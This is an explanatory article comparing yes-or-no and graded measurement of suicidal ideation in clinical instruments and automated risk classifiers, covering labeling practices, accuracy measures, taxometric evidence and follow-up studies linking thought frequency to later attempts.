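# Yes-or-no versus graded measurement of suicidal ideation in automated risk classifiers, and what it means for care

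## What is suicidal ideation, and how is it measured?

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself. It is common. *A test of invariance of the construct of suicidal ideation* (Mandel, Kleiman and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal estimate that 15.2 million Americans had serious thoughts of suicide in a single year. Most people who have such thoughts never make an attempt, but the thoughts are distressing and are an important risk factor for suicide. Anyone who has them can reach a trained listener at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

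Researchers, hospitals and technology companies now use classifiers, computer programs that sort cases into groups, to look for suicidal ideation in medical records, questionnaire answers, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Most of these programs learn from a binary label, which marks ideation as either present or absent. Mandel and colleagues observe that clinicians often treat ideation the same way in routine practice, although it is more complicated than that. The term covers both a wish, on a single evening, not to wake up and a plan that someone has had for years. Whether one label is adequate for both depends on what information it leaves out.

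### Where ideation begins and ends

Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without a thought of killing oneself. Active ideation is any thought of killing oneself, with or without a method, intent or plan. Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, and add that active ideation ranges along its own continuum from general thoughts to thoughts with intent and a plan. They also object to the long-standing practice of treating passive ideation as a low-risk gateway to active ideation, because earlier studies link passive ideation to later attempts as well.

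Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Mandel and colleagues call an idea that concerns only dying "death ideation" and do not count it as suicidal. To them, a suicidal thought has to be about killing oneself, and the person has to find it at least somewhat desirable. A survey of older adults, *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, reserves "active" for people who have made concrete plans, taken steps or seriously considered an attempt in the past year. So a person who wishes not to wake up has suicidal ideation under the wider definition but not under Mandel's, even before a classifier is applied.

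Ideation also has an upper limit, where thought turns into behaviour. Columbia University's form for the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), an interview widely used in clinics and research, has a separate section for behaviour. This section covers actual attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped in time, and preparatory acts such as giving valuables away. An act counts as an attempt if the person had even a partial wish to die, whether or not injury followed. Working out a plan in one's head is still ideation, but any step to prepare for it counts as behaviour.

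### Two people, one label

Under the wider definition, a yes-or-no question about ideation would record it as "present" in both of these invented people. Twice in the past fortnight, a week apart, Mara lay awake after a bad day and wished she would not wake up. Each time the wish passed within minutes, and she could easily turn her mind to something else. She had never felt it before. Tomas has had thoughts of killing himself for three years. They come almost every day and last for most of it, and he cannot stop them. He has begun to work out a plan and has some intention of carrying it out.

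Mara and Tomas differ on every dimension clinicians use. Severity is how far ideation has moved from a passive wish towards a plan with intent, with Mara at the low end and Tomas at the high end. Frequency is how often the thoughts come, duration is how long each spell lasts, and controllability is how easily the person can put the thoughts aside. Intensity is a looser term for how strong and hard to control the thoughts are, though in the C-SSRS it is a score that covers several of these dimensions. Chronicity is how long the ideation has persisted or recurred, over months or years.

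The details of Mara's and Tomas's cases are consistent with each other, but real cases are less consistent. Someone may have wished to be dead every day for ten years without ever thinking of suicide, and someone else may go from no thoughts to a plan within a day. In interviews for *What makes a perinatal woman suicidal?*, mothers described chronic thoughts, in which they weighed up suicide as an option, and acute thoughts that brought an immediate need to die. Neither a yes-or-no label nor a severity level alone can distinguish chronic from acute thoughts.

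### Four instruments

The C-SSRS is the most detailed of the instruments that matter here. Its severity rating has five levels:

1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, intent or plan;
3. thoughts that include a method, but no specific plan and no intent to act;
4. thoughts with some intent to act, but no specific plan;
5. a plan, partly or fully worked out, with some intent to carry it out.

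The interviewer asks about levels 1 and 2 first, and asks about the other three only if the person says yes to level 2. The grade is the highest level with a "yes", so it comes from a few yes-or-no answers. The standard form covers the past month and the time in the person's life when they felt most suicidal. A follow-up form from Columbia University uses the same questions to cover the period since the last contact.

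Anyone who says yes to level 1 or 2 then answers five intensity questions about their most severe ideation.

| Intensity item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Under once a week | Weekly | 2–5 times a week | Daily or nearly so | Many times a day |
| Duration | Seconds or minutes | Under an hour | 1–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Over 8 hours or continuous |
| Controllability | Easy to control | A little difficulty | Some difficulty | A lot of difficulty | Unable to control |
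| Deterrents (family, religion, fear of pain) | Definitely stopped the person | Probably did | Uncertain | Most likely did not | Definitely did not |
| Reasons | Wholly to get attention, revenge or a reaction | Mostly that | Both equally | Mostly to end pain | Wholly to end pain |

Mara's ratings on the top three rows are 2, 1 and 1, and Tomas's are 4, 4 and 5. The last three items also allow a 0. On controllability, oddly, a person who makes no attempt to control the thoughts gets a 0, which is lower than the 1 for a person who controls them easily. Adding up the five ratings also means including the bottom row, which rates a motive rather than an amount.

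Most people asked about suicidal thoughts in a clinic answer something much shorter, the nine-item PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. In item 9, they report how often, over the last two weeks, they have had thoughts of being "better off dead" or of hurting themselves in some way. The answers are "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) and "nearly every day" (3). Mara would tick 1 and Tomas 3. The item measures only how often the thoughts occur. When clinicians use the questionnaire to diagnose depression, they reduce this answer to yes or no. Under the rules in *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), the other eight symptoms count only if they were present at least "more than half the days", whereas item 9 counts if the thought was present at all.

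Item 9 joins two different thoughts with an "or", and researchers have interpreted it in incompatible ways. *Workplace Bullying and Suicidal Ideation* counted answers of "several days" or more as active ideation. *Resilience and social support as protective factors against suicidal ideation*, a study of students, used the same item to measure passive ideation. *Depressive Symptoms Mediate the Association Between Family Functioning and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* left the item out of its main analysis because it overlaps with thoughts of self-injury that involve no wish to die.

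*Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, with a structured diagnostic interview. Six pilots reported such thoughts on item 9, the interview found current ideation in three, and only two were positive on both. The seven pilots who were positive on at least one measure are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that someone can be positive on one instrument and negative on another. According to the University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* page for clinicians, a competent person should assess the patient further after a positive answer.

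The Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation is a 21-item questionnaire about the past week. Each item offers three statements of increasing strength, such as no wish to die, a weak wish, and a moderate to strong one (Harris, Haddock and colleagues, 2021, *Psychometric properties of the Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS)*). Items 4 and 5 cover active and passive ideation, and a respondent who reports neither skips to two closing questions about past attempts (*Self-perceived burden, perceived burdensomeness, and suicidal ideation in patients with chronic pain*). The first 19 items, each scored from 0 to 2, add up to a total between 0 and 38. They cover topics including the wish to die, the frequency and length of the thoughts, planning and preparation, but the total does not show which of these contributed to it.

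The Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS) has five items, each rated from 0 to 10 for the past month: how often the thoughts came, how much control the person had over them, how close they came to an attempt, how tormented they felt, and how far the thoughts interfered with daily life. According to the developers' page, the Australian National University's *Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS)*, the control item is reverse-scored, so less control adds more points, and the total runs from 0 to 50. A respondent who answers "never" to the opening question skips the rest and scores zero. Since that question is about suicide, Mara, who has only wished not to wake up, might well answer "never" and so count as having no ideation. The total has the same weakness as Beck's, because a person with rare thoughts and no control over them can get the same score as a person with near-constant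 thoughts and good control.

| | C-SSRS | PHQ-9 item 9 | Beck scale | SIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes, five levels | No | Yes, within a total | Only closeness to an attempt |
| Frequency | Yes | Yes, in days | Yes | Yes |
| Duration of a spell | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Controllability | Yes | No | Control over acting on the thoughts | Yes |
| Distress and interference | No | No | No | Yes |
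| Chronicity | No | No | No | No |
| Period | Past month and lifetime worst point | Two weeks | One week | One month |

The row for chronicity is empty because the C-SSRS form has spaces for the dates of a person's first, most recent and most lethal attempts, but none for the date when the thoughts began. An interviewer can compare the lifetime and past-month ratings and learn that the ideation was once more severe, but not when it began. Tomas's three years of suicidal thoughts would appear only in free text, if at all.

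All these scales assume that ideation comes in degrees, but people with suicidal ideation could instead form a distinct group, in which case a binary label would be the natural choice. Carvalho, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistently ambiguous*, using the answers of 547 adults to the Beck scale and 989 adults to the SIDAS. They simulated data with two separate groups and data with a smooth continuum, and checked which the real answers resembled more. Their index runs from 0 (continuum) to 1 (distinct groups), and values between 0.40 and 0.60 are inconclusive. The results were 0.46 and 0.45, and an earlier meta-analysis they cite found 0.48. The participants were online volunteers rather than patients, and the SIDAS analysis had to drop the frequency and control items, so later studies may give a clearer answer. For now, anyone who draws a line between "present" and "absent"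 has to justify it by its usefulness, because nobody has shown that a natural boundary exists.

### Label, score and action

A classifier is trained on examples that each pair an input, such as a post, a clinician's note or a week of survey answers, with a label. The label may come from a human reader or from one of the instruments above. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It can then give a new input a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone chooses a cut-off on that score, and a person or another program acts on the result.

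The label, the score and the action can each be binary or graded, and the choice for one does not determine the choice for the others. The label can be "present" or "absent", or it can be one of the five C-SSRS levels. The program nearly always computes a graded score, though a clinician may see only whether it passed the cut-off. The action can be the same alert for everyone flagged, or it can range from a leaflet to an urgent call.

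A program trained only on examples labeled "present" or "absent" can still produce a graded score, but that score doesn't measure severity. A score of 0.95 means that the input closely resembles the "present" examples. Mara, who might write plainly about her bad evening, could well score higher than Tomas, who has learned to be guarded, even if his ideation is more severe.

Kentopp and colleagues used graded ratings as inputs to their classifier but a yes-or-no label as its outcome. Seventy-eight adolescents who had recently been in psychiatric hospital answered a short survey on their phones each evening for 28 days, rating the frequency of passive ideation from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("all the time"). For the label, the researchers reduced this rating to present or absent, reasoning that any passive ideation warrants a response and that clinicians know the accuracy measures used for binary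 outcomes. The inputs stayed graded, and the most useful were each adolescent's own recent averages for the duration and frequency of passive ideation. The study's safety procedure was also graded. Any report of ideation brought up an automatic message with emergency contacts, while a report of intent, a plan or an attempt led an on-call clinician to get in touch.

### Counting the mistakes

The usual accuracy measures all come from a table of four counts. Kroenke and colleagues provide an example from a study in which 580 patients filled in the PHQ-9 and a mental health professional who had not seen the answers then interviewed each of them. The condition is major depression and the test is the whole questionnaire, with a cut-off of 10 points out of 27, but the arithmetic is the same for a classifier of suicidal ideation.

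| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more (flagged) | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| Score below 10 (not flagged) | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the test flags, is 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 472 of 539, also 88%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, is much lower, at 36 of 103, or 35%. Non-cases outnumber cases thirteen to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If only one patient in a hundred had major depression, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

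The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The PHQ-9 reached 0.95 in this sample, and Kentopp and colleagues report 0.90 for their forecasts of next-day passive ideation. Even with a high AUC, a flag can be wrong most of the time, as the 35% shows. The AUC also doesn't show whether people at the top of the ranking are in more danger than those in the middle, unless the label itself had grades.

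Among the same patients, all 103 who scored above the cut-off would get the same positive flag, but the proportion with major depression rose sharply with the score. It was 17% (8 of 48) among those who scored 10 to 14, 39% (14 of 36) among those who scored 15 to 19, and 74% (14 of 19) among those who scored 20 or more.

Raising the cut-off on a suicidal ideation scale flags fewer people without a suicide plan but misses more people with one. In the SIDAS developers' online survey of 1,352 Australian adults, a cut-off of 1, which counts any ideation, identified 85.5% of people who had made a plan in the past year but also flagged about a third of those who had not. A cut-off of 21 flagged only 4% of people without a plan but missed six in ten of those with one. The developers keep both cut-offs, treating any score above zero as a sign of risk and 21 or more as a sign of high risk. Because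 respondents reported plans from the past year, these figures show how well current thoughts match recent history. They do not show whether a high score predicts an attempt.

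## Why do most classifiers learn a yes-or-no label?

The SIDAS developers kept two cut-offs on one scale, but most people who build classifiers keep only one, and many start from data that had no scale. *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2019), an early survey of the field, defined the task as determining whether a person has suicidal thoughts. *Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital Using Multi-Label Classification* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a later review of 35 machine learning studies that predict suicidal behaviour, all of them binary. That is partly because the review covered attempts as well as ideation. An attempt in a given period either happened or didn't, but thoughts are harder to sort that way.

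Even so, researchers who study only ideation mostly do the same. *Suicidal Ideation Detection on Social Media* (Abdulsalam and Alhothali, 2022) reviewed 24 studies from 2014 to 2020, most of which used the labels 0 (not suicidal) and 1 (suicidal). Among the few exceptions, one team sorted tweets into "strongly concerning", "possibly concerning" and "safe to ignore", and told its annotators to choose "safe to ignore" when in doubt. Another used four levels. A third scheme had seven classes, but most of them were topics, such as prevention campaigns, news reports and flippant remarks, rather than additional grades.

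Researchers were still building binary datasets in 2026. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) includes 37,821 posts that two coders sorted into suicidal and non-suicidal. Researchers also sometimes merge graded labels into two categories. *Menta* (2025), a paper on a small language model, uses data from the same 500 online users twice, once with five risk levels and once with two.

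### Four routes to "present"

The simplest way to get a yes-or-no label is to apply a cut-off to a questionnaire answer. Researchers commonly count suicidal ideation as present if a person gives any answer above "not at all" to PHQ-9 item 9. *Predicting suicidal ideation from depression screening data* did this for 44,922 US adults and trained models to predict the result from the other eight answers. Mao, Shalaby and colleagues (2025), in *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge*, applied the same cut-off to 1,004 psychiatric patients in Alberta, Canada, who were due to go home within a week. They report that 48.9% had suicidal ideation, which their abstract calls "active suicidal thinking", although a wish to be dead is enough for a positive answer. The cut-off also gives the same label to a patient whose thoughts stopped ten days ago and a patient who had them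 this morning.

A longer period makes the label even broader. In *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026), ideation was "present" if a veteran had thought about killing themselves at least once in the past year, so someone who had the thought once, eleven months ago, got the same label as someone who had it every day. The researchers trained their models on one survey and tested them on the same veterans' answers about a year later. They compared the models with the PHQ-2, which consists of the first two PHQ-9 questions and asks about low mood and loss of interest but not suicide.

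The PHQ-2 did surprisingly well, with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.85 to 0.88 for models with 32 variables, including past attempts and personality traits. Models limited to nine variables that clinics normally have scored 0.78 to 0.83, against 0.80 for the PHQ-2 in that comparison. About three in four people flagged by the 32-variable models had no ideation. Of the people those models did not flag, 95% to 98% had no ideation, but that is easy to achieve when few people have it. Testing the models on the same people probably also inflated their results. The researchers concluded that the gain might not justify the extra complexity.

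One possible explanation is the label. If a single suicidal thought in twelve months counts as "present", the label may mostly track general distress, which the PHQ-2's two questions about mood already measure. The answers to those questions also remained among the strongest predictors in the 32-variable models. The larger models might have been better at identifying veterans with frequent thoughts, but a binary outcome can't show that.

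Classifiers that read posts usually have no questionnaire to draw on. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a review of 25 studies, found that most used social media data, mainly from Reddit and X. On Reddit, the forum where a post appears can serve as a yes-or-no label. One dataset that Abdulsalam and Alhothali describe labels 3,549 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, as 1 and 3,549 popular posts from elsewhere on Reddit as 0. This takes little effort, but people also post in crisis forums to support others, and people with suicidal thoughts post in other places. Another dataset, which the experiments in *Menta* also use, has 1,895 posts and labels those from suicide-related communities as ideation and those from depression communities as non-suicidal. Its creators then ran a program to correct labels that were probably wrong.

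Human coders can avoid some of these errors, but they still need a rule. The coders for *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* labelled a post suicidal if it contained an overt intention, a past attempt or concrete planning. They labelled it non-suicidal if it dealt with public matters or was casual conversation with no mention of ideation. A post by Mara, who wished not to wake up but had no intention, attempt or plan, fits neither description. Some of the non-suicidal posts came from a geopolitics community, so a classifier could label many of them correctly just by telling personal distress from politics.

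Annotators can also reduce a graded scale to a yes-or-no label. For *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a study of adolescents' posts, two annotators learned the C-SSRS guidelines and then recorded only whether a post contained suicidal ideation or behaviour. A post about a passing wish to be dead therefore has the same label as one about an attempt.

The remaining source of labels is clinical notes, which researchers use because diagnostic codes miss many cases. Li and colleagues cite a study in which only 3% of patients whose notes indicated ideation or an attempt had a matching code. They collected 500 admission notes from a psychiatric hospital in Houston and marked a note as positive for ideation if it mentioned suicidal thoughts or plans, which gave 294 positive notes. They also labeled attempts, exposure to another person's suicide, and self-injury without intent to die, and one note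 could have several labels. This is more informative than a single label, but each label was still yes or no, so a note that mentioned a plan got the same ideation label as one that mentioned only thoughts.

Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Before the Labels* that identical yes-or-no labels cover statements that differ in time, negation and certainty. A current thought, a thought from years ago and a clinician's suspicion could all be labeled "present". Some datasets have one label for a whole hospital stay, which would not show that a patient arrived with a plan and left without one. Garg and colleagues argue that these labels record what clinicians judged and wrote down, and that researchers should examine the assumptions behind them before treating the labels as the truth about a patient.

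### How far the cut-off moves the numbers

Shin and Bae (2026), in *Negative Parenting Attitudes and Adolescent Suicidal Ideation*, used answers from 2,224 South Koreans aged 17 and 18 in a national youth panel. The panel's only item on suicidal ideation is the statement "I have thoughts of wanting to die", with no period specified. Of the adolescents, 52.1% answered "not at all true", 39.3% "not very true", 7.8% "somewhat true" and 0.8% "very true". Shin and Bae counted the last two answers as suicidal ideation, but they could have set the cut-off at any of three points.

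| Answers that count as "present" | Adolescents | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "Very true" only | 18 | 0.8% |
| "Somewhat true" or "very true" (Shin and Bae's choice) | 192 | 8.6% |
| Anything except "not at all true" | 1,066 | 47.9% |

Counting the 874 adolescents who answered "not very true" as positive would raise the share of positives from 8.6% to 47.9%. Their answer is hard to interpret, because some may have meant that such thoughts are rare or weak, and others may have been politely saying no. Shin and Bae's label groups all 874 with the 1,158 who rejected the statement outright. Of the 192 positives, 174 answered only "somewhat true", so a classifier trained on this label would learn mainly from them and very little from the 18 who answered "very true".

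Similar prevalence figures can also come from different rules. Tröster, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *The role of adult romantic attachment*, report suicidal ideation in 8.7% of 633 adult survivors of childhood cancer in Germany. That is almost the same as the Korean figure, but they counted every answer to PHQ-9 item 9 above the lowest. The equivalent rule gives 47.9% in the Korean data.

Hospitals have the same problem when they screen patients. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Scudder, Rosin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 43 studies of children and young people in emergency departments. The four tools used most often in those studies define a positive result differently.

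| Tool | What counts as positive |
|---|---|
| Ask Suicide-Screening Questions | "Yes" to any of four questions, including one about attempts at any time in life; often "no response" too |
| C-SSRS | Usually any recent ideation, or an attempt |
| Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire | At least 41 of 180 points, a recent attempt, or three "critical" answers (lower thresholds in the junior version) |
| Risk of Suicide Questionnaire | "Yes" to any of four questions, including one about a recent stressful event |

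A patient can screen positive on the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions because of an attempt years ago, with no ideation now, or because they declined to answer. Researchers began to count "no response" as positive after they found that patients who declined to answer resembled those who said yes. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a patient can screen positive without reporting anything. On the Risk of Suicide Questionnaire, nearly 80% of patients in one study said yes to the question about stress.

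Definitions of a positive result also vary between studies that use the same tool. One C-SSRS study that excluded passive ideation reported the lowest rate among psychiatric patients, 66%, while the highest in any study was 86%. The study had only 30 patients, so the gap may have other causes. Comparing definitions within one group of patients is more reliable. HEADS-ED, a general mental health tool, has three levels for suicidality: none, ideation only, and a gesture or plan. In a study of 313 young psychiatric patients, 78% were positive if any ideation counted and 25% if only a gesture or plan did. In another study of 639 patients, the figures were 70% and 31%.

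### Do the reasons hold up?

Researchers often justify a binary label by saying that the answers are skewed, since most people report no ideation. Shin and Bae give this reason, but their cut-off increased the skew. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0, and the original Korean answers, scored from 1 to 4, have a skewness of about 0.9. Cutting at "somewhat true" raised it to about 2.9, while cutting at "not very true" would have brought it close to 0. Skew isn't a strong reason for any cut, because ordinal regression, a standard method for ranked answers, doesn't need a symmetrical distribution.

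Shin and Bae also argue that the distinction between presence and absence is clinically relevant. It is, but that doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. Kentopp and colleagues counted any passive ideation as positive on similar grounds, and by that reasoning at least some of the 874 Korean adolescents should be positive too.

A better reason is that severe cases are scarce. Tröster and colleagues had only 55 people with any ideation, and few of them were in the higher categories. They also didn't want to assume that each step up the scale adds the same amount. Treating each answer as a separate category would have avoided that assumption, but some categories would have been too small for reliable estimates.

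Classifiers also have difficulty with rare categories. Only 22 of the 500 notes used by Li and colleagues mentioned exposure to another person's suicide, and two of the four language models they tested found none of them. Even in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a forum dataset with four levels of risk, only about 9% of posts are in the highest level. Merging rare categories is one remedy, but training a single model on several labels can also help. When Li and colleagues trained one model on all four labels instead of a separate model for each, the F1 score for self-injury without intent to die, which had 94 notes, rose from 0.40 to 0.61. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. The same approach might help with rare grades of ideation, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

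Researchers sometimes use a yes-or-no label because they need to combine data from different questionnaires. In *Prevalence and risk factors of suicidal ideation amongst unaccompanied young refugees*, Keller, Eglinsky and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on 623 young refugees in Germany who had arrived without their parents. Interviewers had rated their past-week ideation on the five C-SSRS levels. The 94 in the test group had instead reported, on a different questionnaire, how many times they had such thoughts in the past week. A severity level and a count have no common scale, so Keller and colleagues reduced both to "any" or "none". This mismatch justifies the yes-or-no label better than the reason they give, which is that it made the C-SSRS ratings usable in the classifiers. All four types of classifier can handle more than two levels.

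Even after this step, "any" did not mean the same thing in both groups. Young people in the training group had the C-SSRS interview only if they had first reported thoughts of killing themselves on a depression questionnaire. Someone with only a passive wish to be dead could therefore be labeled "none" without hearing the C-SSRS question about it. Interviewers also asked about past attempts only at this stage, so nobody who screened negative could have an attempt on record. Past attempts were the most important predictor in all four classifiers, and this procedure probably exaggerated their importance.

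The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on a test group that included only seven young people with ideation. Each classifier found six of the seven, a sensitivity of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 97%. Each also wrongly flagged between 14 and 24 of the 87 without ideation, so only 20% to 30% of flags were right. The binary label doesn't show whether the young person a classifier missed had a passing thought or a plan.

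The last reason is simplicity, which is a good reason when people have to read thousands of posts, because two options are quicker to apply than five. Annotators can still disagree about two options. The two annotators for *Reading Between the Signs* reached a kappa of 0.66 on their first 100 posts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then discussed their disagreements, and one of them labeled the rest alone. Five levels would probably have produced more disagreement. Simplicity does not justify a binary label for questionnaires, however, because the grades already exist, and applying a cut-off adds a step and loses statistical information. A researcher who keeps the grades can apply a cut-off later, but nobody can recover the grades from a binary label.

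### Does a natural boundary exist?

A real divide between people with and without suicidal ideation would be a better justification than any of these. Carvalho and colleagues looked for one with taxometric analysis, a set of statistical methods that test whether people fall into two distinct groups (a "categorical" structure) or differ only by degree (a "dimensional" one). Researchers need at least three indicators, which are scores that should differ strongly between the supposed groups, and they usually apply three methods:

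- MAMBAC ranks people on one indicator and moves a cut along the ranking. At each point it compares the average of another indicator above and below the cut. If there are two groups, the difference is largest near the boundary, so the graph forms an arch.
- MAXEIG divides the ranking into slices and measures how closely the other indicators go together in each. They go together most closely in slices that contain a mixture of both groups, which also produces an arch.
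- L-Mode combines the indicators into one underlying score and checks whether its distribution has one peak or two.

Skewed answers can distort these graphs even if there are no groups, so the simulated data with which researchers compare the real data have the same skew. The fit index is

index = d(dimensional) ÷ [d(dimensional) + d(categorical)],

where d is the distance between the real curve and the simulated curve in question. The index is 0.5 when the real curve is equally far from both.

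The three methods did not agree with each other in either of the samples that Carvalho and colleagues studied.

| Method | Beck scale (547 people) | SIDAS (989 people) |
|---|---|---|
| MAMBAC | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| MAXEIG | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| L-Mode | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The MAMBAC results leaned towards two groups, while the results of the other two methods leaned towards a continuum. (One sentence in the paper reverses these directions.) The methods' estimates of how large a distinct group would be also varied widely, from 15% to 62% of the sample for the Beck scale and from 21% to 72% for the SIDAS. If there were a clear group, the estimates should have been closer together.

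The main Beck analysis also left out everyone who reported neither active nor passive ideation, which reduced the sample from 2,014 to 547. It therefore tested for a boundary among people who already had some ideation, whereas a binary label separates people with ideation from people with none. Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis with everyone included, and the result was still ambiguous. They suggest that different parts of ideation may have different structures. Frequency might vary by degree, for example, while an active desire to die or the start of planning might be a more sudden change.

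Earlier studies also disagree, and a meta-analysis that combined them, by Siddaway and colleagues (2021), was inconclusive. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk* that two of the six earlier analyses found a categorical structure and four found a dimensional one. The categorical findings came from Witte and colleagues (2017), who concluded that people at high risk of suicide are categorically distinct from people at low risk, and Rufino and colleagues (2018), who studied hospital inpatients. Park and colleagues count a 2015 study by Orlando and colleagues as dimensional, but Carvalho and colleagues cite the same study as evidence for a categorical structure.

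Witte and colleagues included the number of past attempts among their indicators, so the divide they found may have more to do with attempts than with thoughts. Park and colleagues used separate sets of indicators for ideation and for the step from thought to action in 1,052 outpatients with mood disorders in Seoul. The ideation set covered how long the thoughts lasted, the answer to PHQ-9 item 9, and whether patients felt their death would be a relief to others. The other set covered planning, deterrents and the number of past attempts.

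| Indicators | Men (384) | Women (668) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Step from thought to action | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The result for ideation was dimensional in women and ambiguous in men. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical support for dividing patients into high-risk and low-risk groups on ideation alone. The only sign of a natural divide was a weak one in men, on the indicators that concern action. The value there was 0.60, which is categorical under the ambiguous range Park and colleagues use (0.45 to 0.55) but borderline under the wider range Carvalho and colleagues use (0.40 to 0.60).

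The high-risk group would also include about 63% of the men, so a clinic couldn't use it to decide which few patients need help first. Because Park and colleagues didn't follow the patients over time, they don't know whether men in this group are more likely than the others to attempt suicide later.

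## How much does the frequency of the thoughts matter?

Unlike Park and colleagues, other teams have followed patients for a year or more. They have usually used PHQ-9 item 9, because American health systems already had over a million answers on file. Since item 9 records only frequency, these studies test only whether people who have the thoughts more often are more likely to attempt suicide or die by it.

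### What happened after the answer

The psychiatrist Gregory Simon and his team first studied one health system in Washington State and Idaho. They collected 207,265 questionnaires from 84,418 patients aged 13 and over, most of whom were in mental health treatment, and searched medical records, insurance claims and death certificates for later suicide attempts and deaths. About 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide within a year, compared with about 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". The rate of attempts was 91% higher with each step up the scale. Only 46 patients died by suicide, too few for a precise estimate at each answer.

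A much larger follow-up study, *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016), used 1,228,308 questionnaires from 509,945 adult outpatients in four health systems and found 9,203 non-fatal attempts and 484 suicide deaths. Each questionnaire started a new follow-up period, so one patient could contribute several. The risk of an attempt within two years rose from about 0.5% after an answer of "not at all" to 3.5% after "nearly every day", and the risk of death by suicide rose from about 0.04% to 0.19%.

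Louzon and colleagues then tested whether the result held for deaths among US veterans, who are older and mostly men. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* (2016) covers 447,245 questionnaires from 391,492 veterans, 310 of whom died by suicide within two years. The table gives hazard ratios from both studies, meaning the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group, here the people who answered "not at all".

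| Answer to item 9 | Attempt, 2016 outpatients | Suicide death, 2016 outpatients | Suicide death, veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several days | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| More than half the days | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.15 |
| Nearly every day | 7.9 | 6.7 | 2.85 |

All these figures are adjusted for the other eight PHQ-9 answers, so frequent suicidal thoughts are not just a sign of worse depression. In the outpatients, the adjustment lowered the ratio for attempts after an answer of "nearly every day" only from 10.3 to 7.9. The veterans' ratios are lower partly because the difference between answers shrinks with time, and their ratios average over the whole follow-up, while the outpatients' ratios apply 30 days after the questionnaire.

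In the first column, patients who answered "several days" had 2.8 times the attempt rate of those who answered "not at all", and patients who answered "nearly every day" had 2.8 times the rate of those who answered "several days". A binary label marks these last two groups as "present", even though their attempt rates differ by the same factor as those of "absent" and the lowest positive answer.

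The evidence on deaths is weaker. The ratios rise in the expected order in both studies, but Simon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in deaths between "several days" and "more than half the days" at any point. The confidence intervals for veterans also overlap, at 1.24 to 2.46 for "several days" and 1.81 to 4.47 for "nearly every day". Someone who cares only about deaths could reasonably say that these data best establish the step from "absent" to "present".

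The measured rise in risk with more frequent thoughts may be inaccurate for two reasons. Clinicians usually saw the answers and could act on them, so the figures show the risk that remained after any care patients got. If patients with frequent thoughts got more help, the rise would have been steeper without it. The researchers also knew about an attempt only if it led to a medical visit and someone coded it correctly. In the four health systems, 11% to 26% of visits for injury or poisoning had no code for the cause.

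The studies also don't show that frequency itself raises the risk. People who have the thoughts nearly every day may also be more likely to have a plan or to have had the thoughts for years, and item 9 doesn't measure either.

### The same answer in different patients

The risk associated with a given answer to item 9 differs between groups of patients. Penfold, Whiteside and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of item 9 of the patient health questionnaire*, followed 20,363 patients aged 13 to 17 with diagnosed and treated depression. Over two years, the probability of a suicide attempt ranged from 3.3% after "not at all" to 10.8% after "nearly every day". A depressed teenager who reported no thoughts of death or self-harm was about as likely to attempt suicide as an adult outpatient who reported them nearly every day. Risk also rose less steeply with the frequency of the thoughts, threefold in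 the teenagers compared with sevenfold in the adults.

The time scale also varies. Psychiatric News (2019) described a study in which item 9 strongly predicted attempts within 90 days among patients with psychotic disorders. It reported that about one in 30 of those who answered "nearly every day" needed care for self-harm or a probable attempt in that period. In the 2016 study, the rate among general outpatients who gave the same answer took two years to reach that level.

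A classifier that outputs a grade without accounting for the patient's group would still misjudge risk, because grades rank people within a group. A clinician needs to know the group to convert that rank into a probability.

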